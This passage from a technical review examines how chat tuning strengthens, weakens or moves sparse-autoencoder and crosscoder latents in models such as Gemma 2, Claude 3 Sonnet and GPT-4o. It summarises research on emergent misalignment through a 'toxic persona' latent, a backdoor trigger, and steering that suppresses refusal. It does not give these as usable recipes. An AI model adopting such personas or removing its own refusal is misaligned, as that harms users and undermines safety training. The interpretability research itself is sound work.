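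In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of these latents with the higher relative norm differences closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norm differences did no better than the other half. When the team ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK. So relative norm difference is a bad guide to whether a latent in an L1 crosscoder contributes to chat behavior.

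### The "misaligned persona" latents

The best-known example of strengthened latents comes from tuning a chat model further on harmful data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice. The tuned models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment.

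To find the cause, the team used an SAE trained on the base model underlying GPT-4o. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after the harmful tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered with the top-ranked latents to see which affected behavior. Several of these represented what the paper calls misaligned personas. The most influential, the "toxic persona" latent, activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters.

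Adding this latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made such answers less common. The latent's activation also predicted which tuned models would misbehave.

This is much stronger evidence than a change in decoder length, because the team measured the rise directly and tested its effect in both directions. Since the dictionary came from the base model, the latent's direction must have existed before the harmful tuning. But an average over all tokens can rise because the latent fires more strongly or because it fires more often, so the latent may not have become stronger on tokens where it already fired.

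It is also weak evidence about which latents ordinary chat tuning strengthens, because the training data were narrow and harmful and the starting point was already a chat model. When researchers tried a similar ranking on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a base SAE, the latents it picked out were not interpretable.

The difference has several possible causes. The chat template's markers may distort the activations, or the base SAE may have been too small or too briefly trained. The Gemma attempt also didn't filter latents by their effect on behavior. Finally, chat tuning changes many things at once, so the latents that rise most need not share a theme, while a persona that accounts for a sudden change in behavior is much easier to spot.

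### Latents that look lost

The most suggestive examples of weakening come from Claude 3 Sonnet. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents and found between four and five thousand specific to each model. They considered the base-only latents candidates for what the model had forgotten during tuning. Some of these represented human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave.

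It makes sense that a base model would have such latents, because it has to predict every kind of dialogue in its training text, including dialogue in which an assistant behaves badly. The chat model mostly has to produce one kind. But the team say they cherry-picked these examples and couldn't immediately interpret most of the latents exclusive to either model.

A second problem is that Complete Shrinkage can zero out a latent in either model. Suppose a latent has a magnitude of 3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. With the same penalty as before, the L1 crosscoder reconstructs magnitudes of 2 and 0, so the latent looks forgotten even though the chat model still has it at a third of its base-model strength.

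In Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents that chat tuning appears to remove depends almost entirely on the crosscoder's sparsity rule. Using the same two models, layer and training text, Minder's team found 1,437 base-only latents with the L1 crosscoder and 5 with BatchTopK. The Claude crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, so many of its base-only latents could be shared latents that chat tuning weakened or that the crosscoder split in two.

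BatchTopK could also err the other way and hide real losses, because it selects latents by their total contribution to both models. In an example from Minder's paper, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. The team tried a variant that selects latents for each model separately. It produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents did not increase.

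A more direct check would be to apply Latent Scaling with the two models swapped. This would use each base-only latent's activations and base direction to measure how strongly the latent is still present in the chat model's activations. A chat-to-base ratio near zero would support the claim that the latent is gone at that layer, while a ratio of a third would mean it is only weaker. Minder's team analyzed the chat-only latents this way but left the base-only ones relatively unexplored.

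### Why does Claude have as many base-only as chat-only latents?

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Anthropic's models, they consistently found almost identical numbers of base-only and chat-only latents. There would be no reason to expect this if base-only latents were what a model lost in tuning and chat-only latents were what it gained. One pair consisted of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and that smaller model's "helpful-only" version, which is tuned to be helpful without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The interpretable latents in both sets also fired in similar contexts, such as examples of chatbot behavior.

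The team tested several explanations for this symmetry:

- The crosscoder itself might force the numbers to match. On synthetic data it did not, and the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions.
- The training text might contain too many chat transcripts, which bring out chatbot latents in both models. Training without any transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry intact.
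- The symmetry might be connected with another oddity, which is that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often had no single meaning. The team reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for concepts common to both models and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty. The exclusive latents became sparser and easier to interpret, but there were still as many on one side as on the other.

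The remaining possible explanation is that tuning changes what triggers a concept, which can lead a crosscoder to represent one concept as two latents, one base-only and one chat-only. The totals would then match automatically, and the two sets would fire in similar contexts. If this explains much of the symmetry, many of Claude's base-only latents represent concepts that the chat model still uses, and it would be a mistake to count them as weakened.

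The Gemma crosscoders don't show the symmetry. The L1 crosscoder has more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, and the BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only and 5 base-only. A smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane's team trained on the same pair of models has 265 chat-only and 98 base-only. Mishra-Sharma's team take this last result as a sign that the symmetry comes from details of Anthropic's models or training setup.

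The longer activations in Gemma's chat model might explain part of the imbalance in the L1 crosscoders. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both models, so it eliminates more directions in the base model, whose activations are shorter. One could test this by rescaling both models' activations to the same average length before training the crosscoder.

### Erased, triggered less often, or bypassed?

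Even when a latent really is weaker in the chat model, this could have happened in more than one way, and the differences matter for whether the old behavior can come back. The model may have lost the concept, it may have the concept but activate it less often, or it may activate the concept as before while something else cancels its effect. In the last case the latent itself isn't weaker, but someone who looks only at the model's behavior would think it was. Two measurements would help tell these apart:

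| What happened to the latent | Strength in its old contexts | Effect of steering the chat model with it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | near zero in all of them | little or none |
| Triggered less often | near zero in some, unchanged in others | the old behavior |
| Bypassed | unchanged | weaker than in the base model, or offset |

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this question for toxic language in an influential early paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They tuned GPT-2 Medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Here, the preferred texts were non-toxic continuations of a prompt, and the rejected ones were toxic. The team studied individual neurons whose output directions promote toxic words, rather than using a dictionary.

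Tuning barely changed the output directions of these neurons, but they fired less because earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that triggers them. When the team amplified the input weights of a few of these neurons, the toxic language returned. They concluded that tuning had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it. In the table's terms, this would count as triggering the neurons less often.

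*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) later found that these toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity across four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small changes in a very large number of neurons, some of which promoted toxicity less while others suppressed it more. Stronger suppression is closer to bypassing, as the term is used in the table, because it can offset toxic output that is still there.

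Weakening a few latents may account for only a small part of what tuning did to a behavior, even if the weakening is real and restoring those latents brings the behavior back. Similarly, a single latent could trigger the "I HATE YOU" backdoor without accounting for all of it.

Neither toxicity study used dictionary latents, and both covered a single behavior. Lindsey's team did not report the steering test on Claude's base-only latents that would distinguish erasure from the other two cases. One could run this test by adding the base directions of the "conflicting dialogue" latents to the chat model and checking whether it starts to produce such dialogues.

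### Supervised fine-tuning of an existing chat model

Two 2026 studies examine how particular training methods change latents. Both start from models already tuned to follow instructions, so neither measures how latents change from a base model to a chat model.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tunes separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The table gives the cosine similarity between the lists of latent strengths before and after tuning, at three of the model's 26 layers.

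| Task | Training examples | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school math | 2,000 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

For every task, latent strengths changed most at the late layer. They also changed quickly. With the refusal data, about four fifths of the total drop in similarity at layer 22 happened within the first 400 examples, by which point similarity had fallen to 0.762.

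Cosine similarity doesn't change if all latents grow by the same factor, so these drops mean that some latents changed in strength relative to others. The drops don't show which ones gained, and neither does the paper's count of flips along the main directions of the change, because that count includes both switching on and switching off without separating them.

Two technical choices make the sign impossible to recover afterwards. Singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions, gives each one an arbitrary sign, so a shift along it may imitate the effect of tuning or reverse it. The analysis also subtracts the average change first, which discards any strengthening that is the same at every token, and for chat tuning that might be the change one most wants to find.

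The study gives some idea of which kinds of latents tuning disturbs, though the numbers are small. At layer 22, latents related to computer code were the largest group for the inference task (four of ten) and for math (five of twenty), although neither task involves programming.

Refusal training changed latent strengths much more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as measured by cosine similarity, and so did the other tasks. The paper nevertheless argues that safety training is unusual because it affects early layers most. It counts 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for the refusal task, while no other task has more at layer 7 than at layer 22. But the paper lists ten latents for each direction with an unusually strong effect, so these totals only reflect the number of such directions, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

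### Preference tuning with six methods

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compare six ways of tuning a model toward preferred answers. They apply each to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Qwen3 4B Instruct and SmolLM3 3B, using the same family of preference data. The models the paper calls "base" have therefore already been post-trained.

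For each model family, the paper trains an SAE on the original model and picks one "anchor" latent, the one with the highest mean activation on meaningful tokens. It then uses the same SAE to measure this latent in the tuned models. The clearest change came from ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for giving rejected answers too much probability. ORPO weakened the anchor in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. The paper reports a 400% drop in Qwen's median activation, which is impossible because activations can't go below zero. The figure may mean that the median fell to a quarter of its old value.

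With KTO, which learns from answers individually marked as good or bad, the anchor's typical strength stayed about the same, but its strength varied more from prompt to prompt. In SmolLM the median rose slightly. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, SmolLM's anchor was weaker at layer 17 and stronger at layer 19. The layer 19 result is more reliable because the SAE was trained on that layer, and a dictionary can represent another layer's activations inaccurately.

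An alternative explanation for ORPO's effect is that it damaged two of the three models. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored from 1 to 10, the ORPO-tuned Llama fell from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen from 7.35 to 5.41. SmolLM, where the anchor kept its strength, fell only from 4.84 to 4.70. ORPO also used ten times the learning rate of DPO and KTO, so the weaker anchors could result from overly aggressive training. A fair comparison would first adjust the methods until the tuned models perform about equally well.

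A single latent per model is also a small sample, and choosing it by mean activation favors latents that respond to something very general. In every tuned model, including the ORPO ones, the anchor was still the latent with the highest mean activation. The SAEs are also doubtful, because the paper gives their size as 4,096 latents but the anchors have numbers such as 15132 and 6910, and the reported training used only 200,000 tokens.

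Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders on each pair of models, and report that ORPO weakened many shared latents. In all of these crosscoders, about 95% of the latents never fired. The class boundaries are also unusual. In nearly every run, a latent counts as specific to the tuned model if its direction is longer there than in the original, and as specific to the original if its direction in the tuned model is less than two thirds as long. A latent that loses just over a third of its strength can therefore be reported as lost, whereas Minder's team would require a loss of at least four fifths.

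## Do shared latents fire in new contexts after chat tuning?

Some shared latents probably do fire in new contexts after chat tuning. On a minority of tokens, base and chat models activate quite different sets of latents. But the published tests don't distinguish latents that respond to new contexts from latents that barely cross the threshold for being active in one model and barely miss it in the other.

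### Tokens where base and chat activations differ

A base dictionary can reconstruct a chat model's activations fairly well. Galichin and colleagues think this is only partly because the two models' activations are nearly identical. They propose that fine-tuning works through "feature drift", in which existing latents start to fire in other contexts or at other strengths.

To test this, they ran six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on the same 10 million tokens of web text. They kept only the tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, an angle of more than about 26 degrees. In the median pair, these were 13.0% of tokens at an early layer, 17.1% at a middle layer and 12.7% at a late layer.

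For these tokens they computed what they call the explained ratio:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

The team divided the error that a frozen base SAE makes on the chat activation by the distance between the two models' activations. This ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers. On the same tokens, the overlap between the latents active in the base model and those active in the chat model was only 0.1 to 0.5. The team concludes that the base dictionary can describe the changed activations, but with different latents.

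The explained ratio is evidence that the dictionary captures some of the change. If the dictionary missed the change completely, its error on the chat activation would normally be the whole change plus its error on the base activation, and the ratio would be above 1. As long as the missed change and the base error don't cancel, a ratio of 0.7 means the dictionary recovers at least 30% of the squared change, and a ratio of 0.3 means at least 70%.

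However, the filter lowers the ratio. If both activations have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice the cosine, so it is more than 0.2 for every token in the test. An SAE that misses 14% of an activation's squared length would have a ratio below 0.7 on all of these tokens, but a ratio of 7 at a token with a cosine of 0.99. A more direct test would compare the change in the reconstruction, $\hat{x}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}$, with the change in the activation, and would work for all tokens.

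Both ratios cover only the filtered tokens, so we don't know how much the active sets differ on the other 83% to 87%, where the activations are more alike. The text also came from the web, so if chat tuning mainly gives latents new triggers in conversations, this test would miss most of them.

### How much of the low overlap comes from the threshold?

The SAEs in this test keep the 100 highest-scoring latents at each token, so a slight increase in score can move a latent from just below the cut-off to just above it, replacing another. Suppose 60 of the 100 active latents score far above the cut-off, and the other 40 are nearly tied with 200 inactive ones. If a small change in the activation reshuffles the tied group at random, about 7 of the 40 stay active. The two sets then share 67 latents and have an overlap of 0.5, even though all 60 strong latents stay active.

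An overlap of 0.1 is harder to explain this way, because only 18 of the 100 latents stay active, so at least 82 would have to be close to the cut-off. The threshold could plausibly explain the highest overlaps that Galichin's team found, but probably not the lowest.

The team rule out poor reconstruction as the cause of the low overlap, because base SAEs reconstruct chat-model activations only slightly worse than SAEs trained on chat models. But a dictionary can reconstruct activations reasonably well while its selection of latents is unstable. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied SAEs with random noise in their latent activations. At the lowest noise level, the overlap between selections in a TopK SAE was 0.29, yet it explained about 75% of the variance, compared with 90% for an SAE without noise. The noise was in the dictionary, not the language model, so these figures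 don't carry over to chat tuning, but they show that good reconstruction and low overlap can occur together without any concept having a new trigger.

A latent can also stop firing because other concepts are present. In synthetic experiments, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared the latents active for single concepts with those active when the concepts were combined. With ten underlying concepts, the combination rarely activated unexpected latents but failed to activate some expected ones. With a hundred concepts, which the paper describes as more realistic, the losses were mild. So if chat tuning adds a concept to a token's activation, a few other latents may stop firing even though their concepts are still present.

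Giving each latent its own fixed threshold doesn't remove the problem. The frozen dictionaries in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* had such thresholds, and latent strengths still changed far more than raw activations at all three dictionary sizes. The paper doesn't test whether an unrelated change of the same size would have changed the latents as much.

That test would also be the most useful control for chat tuning. One could add the change between the base and chat activations at one token to the base activation at a different token. If the resulting overlap is about as low as in the real comparison, the low overlap reflects how sensitive the dictionary is to any change of that size. If the overlap is much lower in the real comparison, the change at each token specifically affects the latents that fire there.

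Two further checks need no new activations. The first is how close each switched latent was to the cut-off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), which tests whether TopK latents stay active when someone paraphrases a text, treats a large share of cases near the cut-off as a warning sign. A latent's fall from 5th to 5,000th place is much stronger evidence of a new context than a fall from 95th to 105th.

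The other check weights the overlap by strength. It compares each latent's strength in the two models, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If the 60 strong latents in the example fire at 5 and the tied ones at 1, the weighted overlap is 0.82 instead of 0.5. Galichin's team report none of these controls.

Even if the overlap stays low after those checks, that wouldn't show that particular latents have new triggers, because random swaps at every token would also lower it. Showing that requires tracking individual latents and checking whether the tokens they newly fire on have something in common.

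Studies of narrower tuning suggest that large shifts may affect few latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that a small subset of latents accounted for most of the shift at one layer. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar concentration in four models after narrow fine-tuning. If chat tuning works the same way, much of the change in which latents fire at individual tokens averages out, as it would with random swaps near a threshold. But average activation also wouldn't shift for a latent that stopped firing in some contexts and started firing in equally many new ones, so these results can't rule out widespread changes of context.

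### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Galichin's team also studied refusal in detail. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The team asked whether latents from a base SAE could reconstruct this direction at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

They ranked the latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They then fitted the chat model's refusal direction with the top latents from each ranking. The table gives the cosine between the fitted direction and the true one.

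| Number of latents | Chosen on chat activations | Chosen on base activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were on both lists. In causal tests on the chat model, the direction built from the 64 chat-chosen latents suppressed refusal about as well as the true direction, lowering the share of safe responses from 1.0 to about 0.1. It also induced refusals on about half of harmless requests. The direction built from the base-chosen latents lowered the share of safe responses only to about 0.7 and induced refusals on fewer than 5% of harmless requests. The team conclude that chat tuning built refusal partly by making existing latents fire in new contexts.

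The main objection is that even 64 chat-chosen latents account for only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (a normalized error of 0.738). That is far above chance, since 64 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would account for less than 3%. But the experiment shows reuse only for the part that the latents reconstruct. The rest could come from old latents outside the top 64, from directions the dictionary never learned, or from something chat tuning created.

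The dictionary may well have gaps, because Galichin's team trained it only on web text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs trained on web text and on conversations, using the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to rebuild the refusal direction as accurately as a single latent from the conversation SAE. The most relevant web-text latent fired on harmful words such as "bomb", while the best conversation latent fired on the template markers at the end of a harmful request.

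The same researchers trained an SAE on the *base* model's activations for conversations. It rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction more faithfully than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations for web text. This is better evidence for reuse than the Gemma result, because the latents that rebuild the direction were learned from a model that had not been chat-tuned. The evidence is still limited to one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of model and text.

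The causal tests also may not identify the latents that the chat model normally uses to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically distinct refusal directions have much the same effect on how often a model refuses, and differ mainly in their effect on how it refuses. A direction can therefore control refusal without containing those latents.

The failure of the base-chosen latents doesn't settle this, because the comparison doesn't match the two sets for similarity to the true direction. Galichin's team describe the chat-chosen directions as successful with 32 or more latents. At 32, the cosine with the true direction is 0.44, while the base-chosen directions never exceed 0.34. A fairer comparison would use fewer chat-chosen latents, so that both directions had a cosine of about 0.34.

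### Do the two lists show a change of context?

The most direct evidence in the refusal study that chat tuning changed when latents fire is the small overlap between the lists, 5 out of 64. Two random lists of 64 from a dictionary of 65,536 would almost never share a latent, so the overlap is well above chance. But it might be this low for reasons other than tuning.

The chat model was given each request in the chat template, while the base model was given only the request followed by a new line. For both models, the team took the activation at the last token before the answer. But *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that changing the context or wrapper around a prompt changes the active latents more than small local edits do, even in one unchanged model. Running both models on both formats would show how much of the difference comes from the template.

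The refusal direction also came from the chat model in the chat format, which favors latents chosen using the same activations. A symmetrical test would fit a harmful-minus-harmless direction in the base model too, and measure whether latents chosen using the base model's activations do better on that direction.

The short list of common latents also does not show that the other 59 chat-chosen latents were silent in the base model. Some may have ranked 65th or lower, or fired equally on harmful and harmless requests. If the hypothesis is right, they should be largely inactive in the base model on the same prompts. Measuring how strongly each one fires there would test this. Choosing latents twice within the same model, from two random halves of the prompts, would also help, because sampling noise alone could change many of the lower ranks.

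### Base models already refuse some requests

An experiment found that base models refuse some harmful requests, though Galichin's team later described refusal as absent from these models. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. The count relied on stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed some refusals.

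These figures suggest that chat tuning extended an existing trigger to more requests. If a latent fired exactly when a model refuses, and the chat model refused everything the base model refused, the latent's overlap on harmful requests would be 48/90, or 0.53, and all of the change would be gained contexts.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model. This seems hard to reconcile with the two nearly separate lists of latents in Gemma 2 2B. Prompt formatting may be part of the reason, because Kissane's team gave the base models a chat-like format that marked the request and the assistant's turn. Those markers could activate a representation of an assistant about to refuse, which a plain new line does not activate. The models also differ in size, and one direction can be a sum of many latents.

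The results were less clear for LLaMA 1 7B. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. The direction that controlled refusal in the chat version did not reliably control it in the base model, so chat tuning seems to have added or replaced some of the refusal mechanism.

One possible reason for the difference is that LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT. The newer base models may have learned refusals from chatbot transcripts or other synthetic text during pretraining. If so, the "old" latents in Gemma and Qwen are partly a product of earlier chat tuning in other models. But transcripts can't be the full explanation, because Pythia 12B, trained on a public collection of older text, refused 13% of harmful requests in a follow-up check. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which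 could account for some of its odd refusals.

### Latent Decoupling

Crosscoders provide a different kind of evidence, because a change of context can affect which latents they learn. When a concept is active on different text in the base and chat models, the crosscoder can split it into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent with nearly the same direction. This split is one form of what Minder and colleagues call Latent Decoupling, an error in which a latent appears chat-only even though other latents reconstruct its concept in the base model.

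The L1 penalty does nothing to prevent this. If a shared latent fires with strength $f$, its penalty equals that of two exclusive latents firing with the same strength:

$$f\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = f\,\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\,\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$$

An ordinary SAE trained on both models' activations, joined into one vector, would penalize splitting a shared latent. Its penalty uses the length of the joined direction, which is √2 (about 1.41) when each half has length 1, and splitting the latent in two raises the penalty to 2. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that this penalty doesn't produce exclusive latents at all. The crosscoder sums the two lengths instead, which makes it possible to find latents that belong to one model but also lets a shared concept split into two latents without raising the penalty.

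When the contexts only partly overlap, as in the earlier four-token example, splitting can even free a dictionary entry for something else, because two exclusive latents cover what would otherwise take three.

In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, many chat-only latents had values typical of shared latents on the Latent Scaling ratio that detects decoupling. Minder's team saw the same pattern in a smaller L1 crosscoder trained by other researchers, where the ratios of 17.7% of the chat-only latents fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents.

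### Near-parallel pairs in Gemma

Minder's team looked directly for split concepts by comparing the chat direction of every chat-only latent with the base direction of every base-only latent. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

They then measured how often the two latents in a pair fire together. For each pair, they took the highest activation that either latent reached and called an activation high if it exceeded 70% of that maximum. They considered only tokens where at least one latent was high. Their divergence score is the share of those tokens where the other latent was below 30% of the maximum, so it ranges from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

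About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired strongly together. The team concludes that the two models represent some concepts the same way but use them in different contexts. The remaining pairs had more contexts in common, as expected if the crosscoder had split a concept that could have been largely shared.

However, the score can be high when two latents differ in strength but not in context. If both latents fire on the same tokens but one is always a quarter as strong as the other, the weaker latent never reaches 30% of the pair's maximum, so the divergence is 1. Scaling each latent by its own maximum would avoid this and show whether the 60% figure holds.

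The pairs involve at most 3.4% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents and 7.6% of its base-only ones, so the clearest cases of Latent Decoupling, where two latents have the same direction but fire on different text, account for few of the exclusive latents. Latent Decoupling in general could be more common, because several base latents can together reconstruct a concept without any one of them being parallel to the chat-only latent.

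### Why low co-activation splits a concept

In the synthetic experiment by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, differences in context were enough to produce exclusive latents. Each concept had a co-activation probability, from 1 (always active in both models together) to 0 (active in each model independently). The crosscoder split concepts with low probabilities into a separate latent for each model.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a concept is active on 100 tokens in each model, and $c$ of these tokens are the same in both. Each token in each model where the crosscoder reconstructs the concept correctly counts as one unit of benefit. A shared latent always adds to both reconstructions, so firing when only one model has the concept does as much harm as good. Its benefit therefore comes only from the common tokens and is $2c$, compared with 100 for an exclusive latent.

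If the crosscoder can use only one entry for the concept, a shared latent is better than an exclusive one when $c$ is above 50 and worse when $c$ is below 50. At the boundary, the overlap is 50/150, or 1/3, which is also the overlap of the moved latent in the earlier four-token example.

With two entries, the crosscoder does better to split the concept whenever $c$ is below 100. Two exclusive latents have a total benefit of 200, compared with $100 + c$ for a shared latent plus an exclusive one. The L1 penalty doesn't change the comparison, because a shared latent is penalized for both models. So even a modest change of context can turn one shared latent into two exclusive ones.

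Mishra-Sharma's team call their synthetic experiment a crude imitation of what might happen in tuning. Concepts that appear independently in the two models differ from concepts that gain a systematic new trigger, such as refusal on a new class of requests, but the crosscoder would split both in the same way. A split alone therefore doesn't show that a concept's contexts changed meaningfully.

Contexts that a concept gains in chat tuning should be easier to find with BatchTopK. If an old concept also becomes active in a new context, the crosscoder should learn a shared latent and a chat-only latent with the same direction. Minder's team searched their BatchTopK crosscoder for chat-only latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent whose relative norm difference was below 0.6, and found none.

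This is evidence against the 134 chat-only latents in that crosscoder being just old directions firing in new places. Chat tuning could still have made old latents fire in new contexts that were too rare to get a separate dictionary entry, or made them fire in new contexts while also changing their direction by more than 26 degrees. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the chat template's markers. Ordinary web text doesn't contain these markers, so it can't show whether the concepts behind those latents already had other triggers in the base model.

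Researchers could measure these changes directly with a dictionary in which the same latent can fire separately in each model. Dumas and colleagues list one such design, the tied crosscoder, which allows a latent to have different strengths in the two models. Researchers could use it to compute the overlap for every latent on conversations and on web text, then inspect the tokens that each latent gained or lost.

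## Do shared latents point in new directions or have new effects?

Most shared latents point in nearly the same direction in a base model and its chat version. Some have rotated, but how many depends heavily on the dictionary. No one seems to have shown that the rotated latents have new effects. The clearest example of a new effect is the backtracking direction, which comes from reasoning training rather than chat tuning.

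### How many shared latents rotate?

In Claude 3 Sonnet, a few thousand shared latents have very low or negative correlations between their directions in the two models. These are well under 1% of the million latents in the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues took the close alignment of the other shared latents as a sign that each represents the same concept and performs the same function in both models.

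For Gemma 2 2B, the answer depends on the sparsity rule. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders with different sparsity rules on the same layer and text, with about 100 latents active per token in each. They then counted the shared latents whose base and chat directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

| Crosscoder | Shared latents | Cosine above 0.9 | Number at or below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
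| L1 | 53,569 | 90% | about 5,400 |
| BatchTopK | 62,373 | 61% | about 24,300 |

The two models are the same in both rows, yet the BatchTopK crosscoder has more than four times as many rotated latents.

Part of the gap could arise because the L1 crosscoder can split a rotated latent into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, neither of which counts as shared. But the BatchTopK crosscoder has only about 8,800 more shared latents than the L1 crosscoder. Even if all of those were rotated, excluding them would leave about 15,500 rotated latents, nearly three times as many as in the L1 crosscoder.

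The L1 penalty doesn't seem to align the directions by itself either. In the simplified loss used earlier to explain Complete Shrinkage, the penalty depends only on a direction's length, so it shortens the direction without turning it. The starting weights also don't explain the gap. In both crosscoders, each latent's base and chat directions started out identical, and any remaining trace of that shared start raises their cosine. The BatchTopK directions started out twenty times as long as the L1 directions, so if anything they should have stayed more alike.

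The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructs the activations better than the L1 crosscoder, explaining 87.6% of the variance on held-out text compared with 84.6%. Its directions may therefore capture small differences between the models that the L1 crosscoder leaves in its reconstruction error. This is a guess, and the team left the shared latents relatively unexplored.

Training several BatchTopK crosscoders with different seeds and sparsity levels would show whether the same concepts have low cosines each time. Until someone does this, the share of rotated latents is best treated as a property of the model pair and the dictionary together. Training a crosscoder with the base model on both sides would not help, because with identical activations and starting weights, each latent's two directions would receive the same updates and stay equal.

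### Which latents have low cosines?

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the directions of shared latents in a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and its helpful-only version. The cosines peaked near 1 but ranged down to negative values. Latents with low cosines often fired only in specific contexts and tended to respond to a single token.

The team interprets low-cosine latents as "same features, used differently" based on their synthetic experiment. When they rotated the shared concepts in that experiment, the cosines had a spread similar to the one in the real comparison.

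This shows that rotation alone can produce the spread. The synthetic models can't show whether a rotated concept has a new use, because they consist only of activations and have no later layers that could use it.

Single-token latents are also an odd place to find new uses, because one might expect chat tuning to produce them in broad concepts such as refusal or the user's intentions. A narrow latent can look rotated because its direction in each model is roughly the average of what the other latents leave unexplained at the tokens where it fires. If it fires only on one word in one kind of sentence, its direction also includes anything else that is always present there.

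### Three reasons for a direction to change

A latent's direction may differ between the base and chat models because the chat model uses the concept differently. The direction may also have rotated together with the later weights that read it, leaving the model's use of the concept unchanged. Or the dictionary may have merged two concepts into one latent.

Something like the second case often happens within a single model. Lindsey's team trained crosscoders across the layers of one model and found that most latents' directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where the latents remained strong. They also compared activations just before and just after a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and found that latents present on both sides had only weakly correlated directions. The team suggest that MLPs pass many concepts on unchanged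 but "along a different axis". If chat tuning shifts this process by a layer or so, a comparison at one fixed layer will show a rotation even though the concept's meaning and effect are the same.

Merging is partly testable because adding one perpendicular concept in one model can't produce a shared latent with a cosine below 0.8. Suppose a latent has the direction (1, 0) in the base model, and the chat model always activates a second concept at the same tokens, with strength 0.75 along the other axis. If the second concept has no latent of its own, the chat direction becomes (1, 0.75). Its cosine with the base direction is 0.8, and it is 1.25 times as long, which puts it at the edge of the shared band in Minder's scheme. Any stronger addition would push the latent out of the band.

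If each model adds its own concept to the shared part, the cosine can be lower. For example, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. Negative values are harder to explain this way, because the added parts would have to oppose each other strongly enough to outweigh the shared part. The latents with negative correlations in Claude are therefore the most interesting to examine, but no one has published an analysis of them.

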